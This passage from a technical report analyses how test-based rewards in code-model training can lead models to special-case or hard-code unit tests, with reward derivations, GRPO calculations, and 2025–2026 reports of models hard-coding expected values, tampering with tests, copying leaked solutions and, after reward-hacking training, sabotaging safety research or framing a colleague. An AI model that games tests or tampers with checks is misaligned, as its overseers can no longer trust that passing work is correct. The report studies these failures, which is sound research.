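3. CodeT5 then trained on two objectives with equal weight. One was still to imitate the human solutions, and the other was to earn a higher reward for its own programs.

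### Four outcomes and their returns

CodeRL gave each sampled program one of four fixed scores, or *returns*. The model also wrote a *baseline* program by choosing the most probable token at every step, and CodeRL subtracted the baseline's return from the sampled program's. If the difference was positive, training made the sampled program more probable, and if it was negative, less probable. Later methods compare each program with a group of samples instead.

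| Sampled program | Return | Difference if the baseline crashes | Difference if the baseline fails a test | Difference if the baseline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

A program that prints the sample output always runs. If the baseline program crashes, this program gets a difference of +0.3 and becomes more probable, as does any other wrong program that runs. In the last column, where the baseline passes, a correct program does not become more probable, even if the baseline passes only because the tests are weak.

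A single score for a whole program doesn't show which part was at fault, so the critic divides the credit among the tokens. For each token, it estimates the probability of the outcome that the program in fact had. A program may start well and then use a variable that doesn't exist. The critic should give "runtime error" a low probability at first and a high one after the mistake, so the later tokens take most of the blame. The update is

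**change in parameters ∝ (r − b) × Σ qₜ ∇ log pₜ**

Here r is the return of the sampled program and b is the return of the baseline. The sum runs over the program's tokens, qₜ is the critic's estimate at token t, and pₜ is the probability the model gave that token. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log pₜ makes the token more probable.

### Which tests set the reward

The reward tests were the unit tests that APPS supplies for each training problem, about 21 on average. The model received the problem statement as input, so it usually saw the sample tests but not the others. Le and colleagues limited the input to 600 tokens, which may have cut off the examples at the end of some long statements.

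A look-up program that stored only the sample answers would normally fail one of the other tests and get −0.3. Like ICPC scoring, CodeRL's reward gave no credit for passing only some of the tests. The look-up program would still get +1.0 on the training problems whose hidden tests *Dr. Boot* found to be identical to the examples. Le and colleagues don't report how many such problems there were.

The CodeRL paper warns that a model may "very occasionally" hard-code an if-expression on MBPP, where the prompt contains all three tests. CodeRL's reward came from APPS, and the researchers used MBPP to test how well the trained model did on other problems.

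### Sample tests at generation time

CodeRL also used sample tests after training, when the model was solving new problems. This procedure, called *critic sampling*, left the model's parameters unchanged.

The model first wrote a batch of programs, and the system ran them on the sample tests. If some passed, a second critic, trained to predict only pass or fail, chose a promising opening section from each, and the model wrote new endings. If none passed, that critic picked the failed program it judged most likely to be nearly right. A separate repair model then rewrote this program, given the problem statement and the type of error. The system ran the repaired versions on the sample tests and had the model write new endings for any that passed.

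AlphaCode discarded programs that failed the sample tests, while CodeRL could correct them. Le and colleagues didn't treat passing the sample tests as proof of success, so they also had the model rework programs that had passed. They found that programs passed the sample tests much more often than the hidden ones, and that these false positives limited how much critic sampling could help.

### A gain of ten problems

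With critic sampling, CodeRL reached a pass@1 of 2.69% on the 5,000 APPS test problems, compared with 0.92% for the much larger Codex, which OpenAI hadn't trained on APPS. The reward itself contributed much less. To measure its contribution, Le and colleagues continued training the same imitation-trained model in three ways and had each version submit one program per problem, without critic sampling.

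| Further training | pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 100 |
| Imitation only | 1.50% | 75 |
| Reward only | 1.64% | 82 |
| Imitation and reward | 2.20% | 110 |

The model trained with both objectives solved ten more problems than the model with no further training. With 1,000 programs per problem, critic sampling raised the share of problems solved from 17.78% to 20.98%, a gain of 160 problems. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, likewise attribute most of CodeRL's improvement to the extra generation at test time.

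Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured a pass@1 of only 1.30% in *RLTF* for the released CodeRL model without critic sampling, though they sampled its programs differently. Their own method raised CodeT5's pass@1 from 1.30% to 1.45%, a gain of seven or eight solved problems.

APPS is poorly suited to measuring gains this small. The 60% error rate that AlphaCode's developers found among accepted programs doesn't carry over to CodeRL, because they used a different model and many attempts per problem. Still, a few false positives among the ten extra problems would change the result noticeably. The training tests also came from APPS, so if the reward taught the model a habit that works only because APPS tests are weak, that habit could raise the test score and be mistaken for progress.

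### Two Fibonacci programs with the same reward

Gorinski and colleagues at Huawei discuss programs that a test-based reward can't distinguish. Their example is a function for the n-th Fibonacci number, with three tests: fib(0) = 0, fib(8) = 21 and fib(12) = 144.

```python
def fib(n):
    if n == 0:        # second version: n <= 0
        return 0
    return 1 if n == 1 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
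```

Both versions pass and earn the full reward. For n = −1, the first calls itself with smaller and smaller numbers until Python stops it with an error, while the second returns 0. The researchers prefer the second but acknowledge that the standard sequence isn't defined for negative numbers, so the first isn't clearly wrong. A program that stored the three answers would earn the same reward, even though it would be wrong for almost every n.

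They hoped that a critic might learn to tell better programs from worse ones even when both pass, but it scored the two versions the same to four significant figures. On 62 HumanEval problems for which their model had written several passing programs, the highest-scored programs averaged 33.5377 and the lowest-scored 33.5375. This is unsurprising, because the critic learned to predict the reward, which was the same for every passing program.

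Because few datasets had tests, the researchers also made new training problems. They took 100,000 Java functions with descriptions, used a tool called EvoSuite to generate tests, and converted these to Python. They dropped functions with fewer than two tests, and those whose tests all had the same outcome. They also removed problems that their model couldn't solve in 100 attempts, which left 2,229.

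One published example shows how weak the remaining tests could be. The function should check whether the characters of one string appear in order in another. It has only two tests, one with two quite different strings, which should return false, and one with two identical strings, which should return true. A program that only checks whether the strings are equal passes both.

Such a program could keep affecting training after the model wrote it, because the method stored every program that earned the maximum reward and later trained on stored programs again as examples of success. It had no way to remove a false positive from the store. The store still helped overall, as removing it lowered pass@100 on MBPP from 56.1% to 45.0%.

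### Why reports of learned special-casing are scarce

None of these papers reports a model that learned from its reward to special-case the tests. The best-supported explanation is that the models' prompts seldom contained all the tests used for the reward. CodeRL and RLTF used APPS tests, most of which don't appear in the problem statement. Gorinski and colleagues used MBPP's tests as a reward but gave the model only the description and the first line of the function. A model can't copy an expected answer that isn't in its prompt. It can still guess a yes-or-no answer, though, and repeated training on the same problem would reinforce a lucky guess.

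The training was short by later standards. RLTF took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, with three more machines generating programs, and half the training steps were imitation. Gorinski and colleagues generated about 670,000 programs in their run on MBPP and the new problems combined. If one program in 10,000 special-cased its tests, the model would have written only 67 such programs. They also limited how far the trained model's probabilities could move from the original's, as measured by KL divergence. When they removed this limit, the divergence still stayed below 0.2, and pass@1 on MBPP hardly changed (25.1%, compared with 25.5%). The model had therefore not moved far, but whether longer training would have produced special-casing is conjecture.

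CodeRL's model may have had even less opportunity to learn special-casing. Liu and colleagues describe its training as offline, meaning that it learned from a fixed collection of programs. If the model became more likely to write special-cased programs, the collection wouldn't gain any more of them for training to reward. RLTF and Gorinski's method did collect new programs from the model as it changed, so this can't explain the lack of reports of special-casing from them.

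CodeRL trained its model to imitate human solutions as well as to earn the reward. Imitation plausibly discourages special-casing, since human solutions rarely contain stored answers, though no experiment tested this. CodeRL did worse with the reward alone, but Le and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, in which the updates become too small to be useful.

In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) dropped the imitation objective because they thought it encouraged memorisation. Their system, PPOCoder, used CodeRL's four returns and a penalty for moving away from the original model. It also rewarded structural similarity to a human solution, which may have had much the same effect as imitation. PPOCoder solved 68.2% of MBPP problems with 80 attempts each, compared with a reported 63.0% for CodeRL, and Shojaee and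 colleagues offer this as evidence of less memorisation. But Liu and colleagues list CodeRL at 68.1%, which removes nearly all of the difference. Memorising training solutions is also a different failure from special-casing tests.

Most of these models had between 300 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and they solved few problems. The model that special-cased the Woodall problem without any test reward had 137 billion. Smaller models may have been worse at copying answers from a prompt into a condition, but none of the papers tested this. The code itself may not have been too hard for them, since *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* reports that even its smallest model, with 244 million parameters, wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time. Weakness could also have made overfitting more likely, because more of a weak model's passing programs are wrong and those programs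 earn the reward too.

A model could increase its CodeRL reward by making fewer syntax errors. Le and colleagues found that after training, fewer programs failed to compile and more passed the tests, and RLTF had similar results. These easier gains may have kept the models from finding shortcuts, but this is conjecture.

Credit for passing some of the tests could also have encouraged shortcuts. RLTF added a reward term equal to −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed. Gorinski and colleagues used 50 times the square root of that share, so that the first test passed would count most. On the invented contest problem Route, a program that always answers YES passes eight of the twelve hidden tests, so it would earn partial credit if those tests were used for the reward.

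| Reward | Runs but passes no test | Always YES on Route | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Term added in RLTF | −0.3 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Gorinski and colleagues, before the KL penalty | 0 | 40.8 | 50 |

Under the last rule, a program that ignores its input earns 82% of the maximum reward. The lack of reported special-casing is therefore more surprising for the two later methods than for CodeRL.

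The papers offer good support for the explanation that nobody was looking for special-casing, though researchers knew about it. Liu and colleagues repeat the warning about hard-coded if-expressions in MBPP, but like Le and colleagues, they left the tests in the prompt so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones. Neither group reports how many of its MBPP successes were special-cased. *Automatic Programming* (2024), a survey, includes a program that returns 4 if the input is 2 and 9 if it is 3, as an example of overfitting in program repair.

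Shojaee and colleagues did check for a different shortcut, in which the model just writes simple code that compiles easily. In one experiment, a model completed Python functions, and its reward depended on whether the code compiled and how closely it matched the original. The share that compiled rose from 52% to 98%. The researchers rejected the shortcut as an explanation because the completions were still about as similar to the originals as before.

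The training scores of Gorinski and colleagues could have prompted a similar check. Their model had a pass@1 of 63.4% on the MBPP training problems but 25.5% on the test problems. Special-casing could produce such a gap, but so could memorising correct solutions. A model trained only by imitation had a similar gap (56.6% and 21.3%), so the scores alone are not evidence that the reward caused special-casing. Someone would have had to read the passing programs or run them on slightly changed inputs to find out whether they special-cased the tests.

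## What a reward does that a filter does not

Nobody checked whether the early reward-trained models special-cased their tests, but we can still calculate how a reward would affect special-cased programs if a model occasionally wrote them. The simplest case is a single problem and a model that can assign any probability to each program.

### The ratio that stays the same

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model writes program y before training. The reward r(y) is 1 if y passes every reward test and 0 otherwise. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, as Gorinski and colleagues did. The new model π then maximises

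**Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))**

The first sum is the pass rate. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they diverge. β sets the weight of this penalty.

To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each π(y), add a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

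Solving for π(y) gives

**π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z**

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this short proof. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

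With a pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. If the old model wrote one passing program three times as often as another, so does the new one. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore remains f/(a + f), as it does after filtering. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the best model approaches the "filtered model", the old model restricted to outputs that pass. Of all the models that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the old one in KL divergence.

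So the reward doesn't favour special-casing over solving the problem.

### Two problems

Suppose a model special-cases two problems equally often but is much better at solving one of them. All its other programs fail.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 0.001% |
| Special-cased | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Passes the tests | 4.1% | 0.101% |
| Special-cased share of passing programs | 2.4% | 99% |

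Filtering does not change the model, so its next program for B still has a one in a thousand chance of being special-cased. The next table shows what the model that scores highest under the formula above would write.

| Model | A: correct | A: special-cased | B: correct | B: special-cased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 84% | 2.1% | 0.13% | 12.9% |
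| β = 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.95% | 94.8% |
| β close to 0 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

On B, strong optimisation turns special-cased programs from a rare output into the model's normal answer, although they outnumber correct programs 100 to 1 in every row. In practice β can be small. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a code model with β = 0.01, which makes exp(1/β) about 10⁴³. Taken at face value, that puts the best model in the last row, though a 400-step run like theirs may not reach it.

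A filter can reach the same result on B only by sampling heavily. With ten samples, it returns nothing 99% of the time, and the user learns that the model hasn't solved the problem. The filter would need about 4,600 samples to return a passing program 99% of the time. The trained model writes a passing program on its first attempt, so the user no longer gets an empty result as a warning.

The overall share of special-cased programs also depends on the mix of problems that get a passing program. Suppose there are 90 problems like A and 10 like B. A filter with ten samples per problem returns about 31 programs, nearly all for A-type problems, and 2.8% of them are special-cased. A fully optimised model returns a passing program for all 100 problems, and 12.1% of these are special-cased. The overall share more than quadruples even though the share on each problem stays the same. *The Limits of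 Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that more attempts per problem shifted the mix in the same way, but that shift stopped when sampling stopped.

The penalty also has the benefit of raising the probability of a correct program for B from 0.001% to 1%. If someone later wrote a test that rejected the special-cased programs, 100 samples from the trained model would include a correct program 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% before training.

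The two methods are also harder to distinguish when developers train a model on the programs a filter has kept. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* warns that data sets for reasoning models are often made this way and may contain wrong examples that passed the filter. A model that learned to imitate the filtered programs perfectly would also end up in the last row of the table.

### Without the penalty, the commoner program wins

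Some developers leave out the penalty because they find it too restrictive. Any mixture of passing programs then earns the maximum reward, so a model that always writes the same special-cased program scores as well as one that writes a thousand different correct programs. Which mixture the model ends up producing depends on the course of training.

A language model computes scores called logits and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Suppose, as a simplification, that each program has one logit of its own. Write π for a program's probability, r for its reward and J for the mean reward, which here is the pass rate. Gradient ascent on J then changes the program's logit at a rate proportional to

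**π(r − J)**

Because π appears as a factor, a common program gains faster than a rare one with the same reward. On A, J starts at 0.041. If all correct programs count as one, their logit rises at a rate of 0.04 × 0.959, or about 0.038. The logit for special-casing rises at 0.00096, one fortieth as fast. On B, the logit for special-casing rises 100 times as fast as the one for the correct program. Training therefore pushes the special-cased share of passing programs below its starting 2.4% on A and above its starting 99% on B.

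Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. For two outcomes with equal rewards, the log of their probability ratio changes at a rate of (π₁ − π₂)(r − J). The gap widens, which makes it widen faster. They write that this holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still the expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and at the optimum derived above the old ratio survives for any positive β. Both results can matter in one run, because a small β pulls only weakly towards the old ratio, and training may stop long before that pull takes effect.

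The result for A can reverse if each differently written program is counted separately. The 4% might consist of 100 correct programs with a probability of 0.04% each, while the special-cased programs all look alike and together have 0.1%. The special-cased program would then be the most common passing program, and its probability would grow faster than that of any correct one. A real model falls somewhere between counting programs separately and counting them together, because making one correct program more probable usually makes similar ones more probable too.

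*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) groups outputs into "modes", or recurring ways of solving a problem. In its idealised analysis, the rewarded mode that is most common at the start eventually takes over. A mode with zero probability can never appear, so a reward can't teach special-casing to a model that never tries it.

The better-known result in Rad and colleagues' paper is that errors in the tests slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones. This result doesn't apply to B, even though B's tests accept every correct program and only 0.1% of wrong ones, because it assumes that errors are random. In their model, any wrong program has a small chance of passing each time, so its average reward stays low. But a special-cased program passes every time, so it counts as correct in their equations.

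Even with a penalty, a real model may be unable to keep the old ratios, because it can't represent every possible set of probabilities over programs. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 pass. His small model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. It can, however, repeat one symbol three times. With β = 0.2, the three sequences of repeated symbols received 97% of the probability, and with β = 0.1 a single sequence received 97%. The six other passing sequences, which have about half of the probability in the filtered model, almost disappeared.

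By analogy, strong optimisation may favour whichever passing program is easiest for a model to produce reliably. Copying answers from the prompt into a chain of conditional statements could be easier than working out an algorithm. However, Dymetman's example doesn't involve code, and he presents the general mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

### What happens in a group of eight

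Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and GRPO compares each one with the group:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

As in CodeRL, a program becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Cao and He use groups of eight programs and give a reward of 1 only to those that pass all the hidden unit tests. If k of the eight pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k).

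| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 |

A program that is the only one to pass gets 4.6 times the advantage it would get if six passed. This is useful if the program is correct, because the model has solved a problem it usually fails. But passing programs are more often wrong on hard problems, so the largest advantages go to the passing programs most likely to be wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which makes the two advantages 0.875 and 0.25, so a lone pass still gets 3.5 times as much.

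Early in training, this matters less than the table suggests. A group of eight for B contains a passing program only 0.8% of the time, while about 28% of the groups for A contain both passes and failures. Groups without both leave the model unchanged. The group size also caps the advantage of a passing program for B, which would be about 31 instead of 2.65 if it were calculated with the true mean and standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, likewise reports that comparison within a group underestimates the advantage on hard problems and overestimates it on easy ones.

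Once all eight programs for A pass, A stops contributing to training, and the remaining updates come from problems the model hasn't mastered, such as B. If the model then starts special-casing the tests in every program it writes for B, those programs all pass too. Their advantages fall to zero, and the reward gives the model no incentive to replace them with correct programs.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar standstill. They trained models to add decimal numbers and also rewarded wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer earned the reward. The models' accuracy then stopped improving, at a lower level than training with a strict checker reached.

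### One template for many problems

If training visits a single problem like B ten times with groups of eight, the model writes 80 programs for it, and the chance that even one is special-cased is under 8%. Across a thousand such problems, however, the model would write about 80 special-cased programs and perhaps one correct one. The effect of those 80 rewards depends on whether they reinforce one another, which the calculations so far don't account for because they treat each problem separately.

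A language model uses the same weights for every problem, and it can special-case them all in the same way, by finding the expected outputs in the prompt and writing a condition for each input that returns the stored answer. A reward for special-casing one problem might therefore make it more probable on all of them, including problems like A. A reward for a correct algorithm would help mainly on related problems. Comparing two strings from the right, for example, solves Backspace but doesn't help to find a route to the harbour. GenProg also optimised test results directly, but it couldn't reuse a trick from one bug on another.

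This is a hypothesis. Correct programs also share many features, such as reading the input properly and handling empty lists, and the effect of rewarding those features could spread just as widely.

Egashira and colleagues show that a trick can spread when it works on every problem. In one experiment, their checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of ordinary working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

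The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much reward it earned. When the word earned the false reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. By that reasoning, special-casing should spread mainly from problems like B, where it is almost the only way to earn reward. On problems that a model usually solves, special-casing adds little reward.

The word is an easier trick than special-casing, though, because it is the same for every problem, while special-casing requires a model to find and copy each problem's answers.

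The main contrary evidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small models with MBPP's original tests as the reward, using groups of eight samples and no KL penalty. The tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, and under these conditions training should make the more common passing program even more common. Yet the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow over 400 steps. The models had already written such programs before training, so Zhang concluded that the reward probably selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

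This is evidence against the idea that persistent errors in the tests always lead to runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about the template, because the wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and all 55 in the largest group that Zhang examined were different. Mistakes with nothing in common give a model no shared trick to learn. The models were also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Which tests the model can see

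All of this assumes that special-cased programs pass the reward tests, which depends on how many of those tests the developers put in the prompt.

| Reward tests | Special-casing | Constant answers and heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| All shown | Always passes if it stores every answer | Can pass |
| Partly shown | Passes the shown tests, usually fails the rest | Can pass |
| All hidden | Mostly fails, because there are no answers to copy | Can pass |

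For Backspace, the look-up program normally earns the full reward only in the first row. The suffix program can earn it in all three rows, because its rule doesn't depend on knowing any test in advance.

Hidden tests therefore remove special-casing from B without removing B. If special-casing falls to zero but a wrong rule still passes 0.1% of the time, the calculation gives the same result, and the trained model nearly always writes the wrong rule. This may be harder to notice because the code contains no suspicious constants. But a wrong rule usually applies to only one problem, so it is less likely to spread to others than a template for copying answers.

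### How hidden answers can leak

Training repeatedly on the same problems can weaken the protection hidden tests give against special-casing. Each pass or fail reveals up to one bit of information about the tests, and training stores some of it in the weights. Suppose a problem has one hidden test, whose answer is 7. If the model writes a program that prints 7 by luck, the program earns the reward and training makes it more probable. When the problem comes up again, the model is more likely to write a program that prints 7, and after enough repetitions it may do so whenever it reads that problem statement, even though it never saw the test.

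IOI contestants can learn about hidden tests in a similar way from the feedback on 50 submissions. A model that trains on a problem 20 times, with eight attempts each time, gets feedback on 160 submissions.

Overfitting to hidden tests is much harder when there are several and the reward is all-or-nothing, because a program must get every answer right by luck. Partial credit makes it easier again. On Route, always answering YES passes eight of the twelve hidden tests, and a version that answers NO for very small maps might happen to pass ten. That version would get a higher reward and become more probable, and further conditions could then be added to it. The number of tests passed can also reveal up to 3.7 bits of information per program, compared with one bit for an all-or-nothing reward.

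Answers learned in this way would raise the training reward but be useless on new problems, so a gap between the training reward and performance on them would be a warning sign, though not proof. Developers can largely prevent the leak by using each problem only once. Egashira and colleagues did this to keep repeated exposure from distorting their measurements of the checker's errors.

### Will better models leave problem B behind?

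A natural reply is that B describes a weak model. If a better model solves B 1% of the time and still special-cases it 0.1% of the time, the special-cased share of passing programs falls from 99% to 9%. If it solves B 4% of the time, B is no different from A. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* supports this reply, since it reports higher error rates for weaker models. Training can also help, because what a model learns on problems like A may raise its chance of solving B before it ever special-cases B.

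The reply is right about any fixed set of problems, but it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that better models don't special-case more often. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model can exploit an error in its reward only if it can produce the output that triggers the error, which some models are too weak to do. A stronger model may be better at finding the expected answers in a long prompt and copying them correctly, so f could rise along with a.

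Developers also change the set of training problems. A problem that a model always solves has no effect under GRPO, and a variant called DAPO leaves such problems out of the batch. As models improve, developers need harder problems, and some of these will be to the new model what B was to the old one.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty offers some protection. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with reliable tests, training makes the fastest progress on problems the model solves about half the time. A developer who kept only problems with pass rates between 20% and 80% would exclude B at the start, since almost no programs pass. But the pass rate also counts special-cased programs. If a model special-cased B half the time and still almost never solved it, B would look like an ideal training problem.

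## Models trained on test results, 2025 and 2026

The early papers on test rewards did not establish whether training had taught any model to special-case its tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its models sometimes special-cased tests, and other researchers have since trained models in settings where doing so earns the reward. The evidence comes from developers' reports on their own models, training experiments, and evaluations of finished models. Only the experiments can show that a reward causes special-casing, but they resemble the training of commercial models the least.

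### What developers noticed

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports, in a section called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", that the model occasionally special-cased tests when it edited files and ran tests by itself as a coding agent. Most often, it returned the expected values directly instead of writing a general solution. Separately, it sometimes interfered with the tests themselves.

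The model usually started with a general solution, ran the tests and tried to fix its code when they failed. Special-casing typically came after several failed attempts, particularly when the model couldn't find a complete solution, when the tests conflicted, or when a few unusual inputs didn't fit the general method. These problems are like B in the earlier calculation, where a special-cased program is much easier to find than a correct one.

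Unlike AlphaCode's model, an agent can see which test failed before it tries again. If the suffix program for Backspace failed on the pair wlclsnht and ct, an agent that could read the pair might add one condition that returns YES for it and leave the wrong rule in place. The program would then combine a real attempt at the problem with one stored answer, which is harder to spot than a table of answers.

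*Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post about the release, quotes Anthropic's explanation that user testing missed the behaviour because it is infrequent in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. The post describes the model as reward hacking "often", while Anthropic wrote "occasionally", and the quoted passage gives no count to show which is more accurate.

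Special-casing in training transcripts is consistent with the reward having taught it, but doesn't prove that it did. The model could also have learned it from human code, since programmers patch single cases too. Anthropic found that a system prompt asking for robust, general solutions could reduce the behaviour, so the model could at least partly avoid it when asked. But a prompt can't supply an algorithm the model doesn't know, and on some problems the honest alternative would be to report failure.

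Reward hacking then became a regular subject of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists it among the risks tested, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also covers it. In the Claude 4 card, as quoted by Taucher (2025) in an online discussion, Anthropic defines hard-coding as writing solutions that directly output expected values, and special-casing as writing insufficiently general solutions to pass tests. This definition of special-casing is broader than the one used in this report. It could include the suffix program, which stores no answers, so a rate measured under Anthropic's definition could be higher than the rate of stored answers.

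In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report how often a model used a different shortcut during training. They trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of agent task at once, including CodeWorld, in which a model adds a feature to a software project. Copies of the finished code sometimes remained in build folders and caches. In one early run, the model exploited these copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

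Copied code of this kind can be correct on every valid input, so it needn't overfit the tests, and adding tests wouldn't expose it. When Zhang and colleagues screened the CodeWorld tasks with another model, it failed all eight attempts on 82.66% of the eligible tasks. As in earlier cases, honest successes were scarce, so an occasional shortcut could account for a large part of the reward.

Their method of choosing tasks could make this worse. It reserves most attempts for tasks the model has solved at least once, and favours those with a recent success rate near 25%. Under its formula, such a task gets about 90 times the weight of one the model always solves. If the model passed a task in two attempts out of eight, both times by copying, that task would therefore be among those it practised most. The two percentages cover the whole run, so they don't show whether copying increased during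 training. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified.

### Training with the shortcut in the prompt

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, set up training to reward special-casing. They took 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and changed the tests' expected values to wrong ones. The model could see these tests as *asserts*, lines of code that raise an error if a result differs from the expected value. Correct programs therefore failed, but a program could pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected values.

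Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with GRPO for 24 steps of four problems each, and repeated the training five times. The system prompt hinted at two shortcuts, only one of which, storing answers, is special-casing. In the runs where the model learned to hack, about 100% of the programs used a shortcut by the end, but this figure counts both shortcuts together.

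The result agrees with the calculation for an extreme case of a problem like B. Correct programs never earned the reward, so training could make only shortcut programs more probable. Some runs never learned to hack, as expected, since GRPO can't reinforce a passing program until a run happens to produce one.

Training ran for 24 steps of four problems each, which covers at most 96 problems, and in a single pass the model trained on each problem no more than once. It therefore couldn't have reached a rate near 100% by memorising the answers to particular problems. It must have learned something it could reuse on new ones, as the template hypothesis predicts. But the prompt had already supplied the template, and if most programs used the other shortcut, the result would be weak evidence about how special-casing spreads.

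In four more runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. In nearly all of them, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. Jose and Stastny attribute this to the facts about hacks in the documents and to their favourable presentation. A higher starting probability of hacking would have the same effect in the softmax calculation.

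None of these rates estimates how often a model would special-case tests without being told how. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Jose and Stastny set out to replicate, also put hints about the hacks in the prompt. Their models went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny similarly found that models that had learned to hack behaved worse than models that hadn't, averaged over a set of measures. One measure was a simulation in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a colleague for it.

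When the training prompt stated that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but behaved about as well in the simulations as models that had never learned to hack. The synthetic documents, which carried much the same message, had no such benefit. Jose and Stastny report that another group, Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from the prompt on the models it tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setup. Because the experiment mixes two shortcuts, it can't show whether special-casing alone would have had these side effects.

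*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides the closest evidence from training in which no shortcut was described. It found that the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow, but its models were much smaller and their errors looked like honest mistakes. The larger models in *Maco-RL* found a shortcut unprompted, but that shortcut was copying finished code.

A direct experiment would train the same model twice on ordinary problems with valid tests and no hints, once with all the reward tests in the prompt and once with none. Researchers would count the programs with hard-coded answers at regular intervals during training. If the count rose only in the first run, they could attribute the increase to rewarding answers the model could see.

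Training by imitation can produce similar side effects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on reward-hacking examples, without rewarding them for passing tests. The models then gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example did this much less when tested without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

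Models trained with the prompt still showed the narrow habit without it. Tan and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt described malice in general. A prompt that names the exact trait can suppress it. For example, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capitals under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", and afterwards it almost never answered in Spanish. Telling a model during training to special-case the tests might likewise make it do so less often later, but the Spanish experiment is only weak support for that.

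### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests finished models with the idea that Jose and Stastny borrowed for their training problems. It alters coding tasks so that no program can both follow the specification and pass the tests, and it counts every pass as cheating.

For example, suppose the expected answer for aaa and aaaa in the Backspace sample is changed from NO to YES. A typist can't produce four letters from three, so every correct program prints NO and fails. The look-up program passes once its stored answer is updated, as does a program that prints the new sample output.

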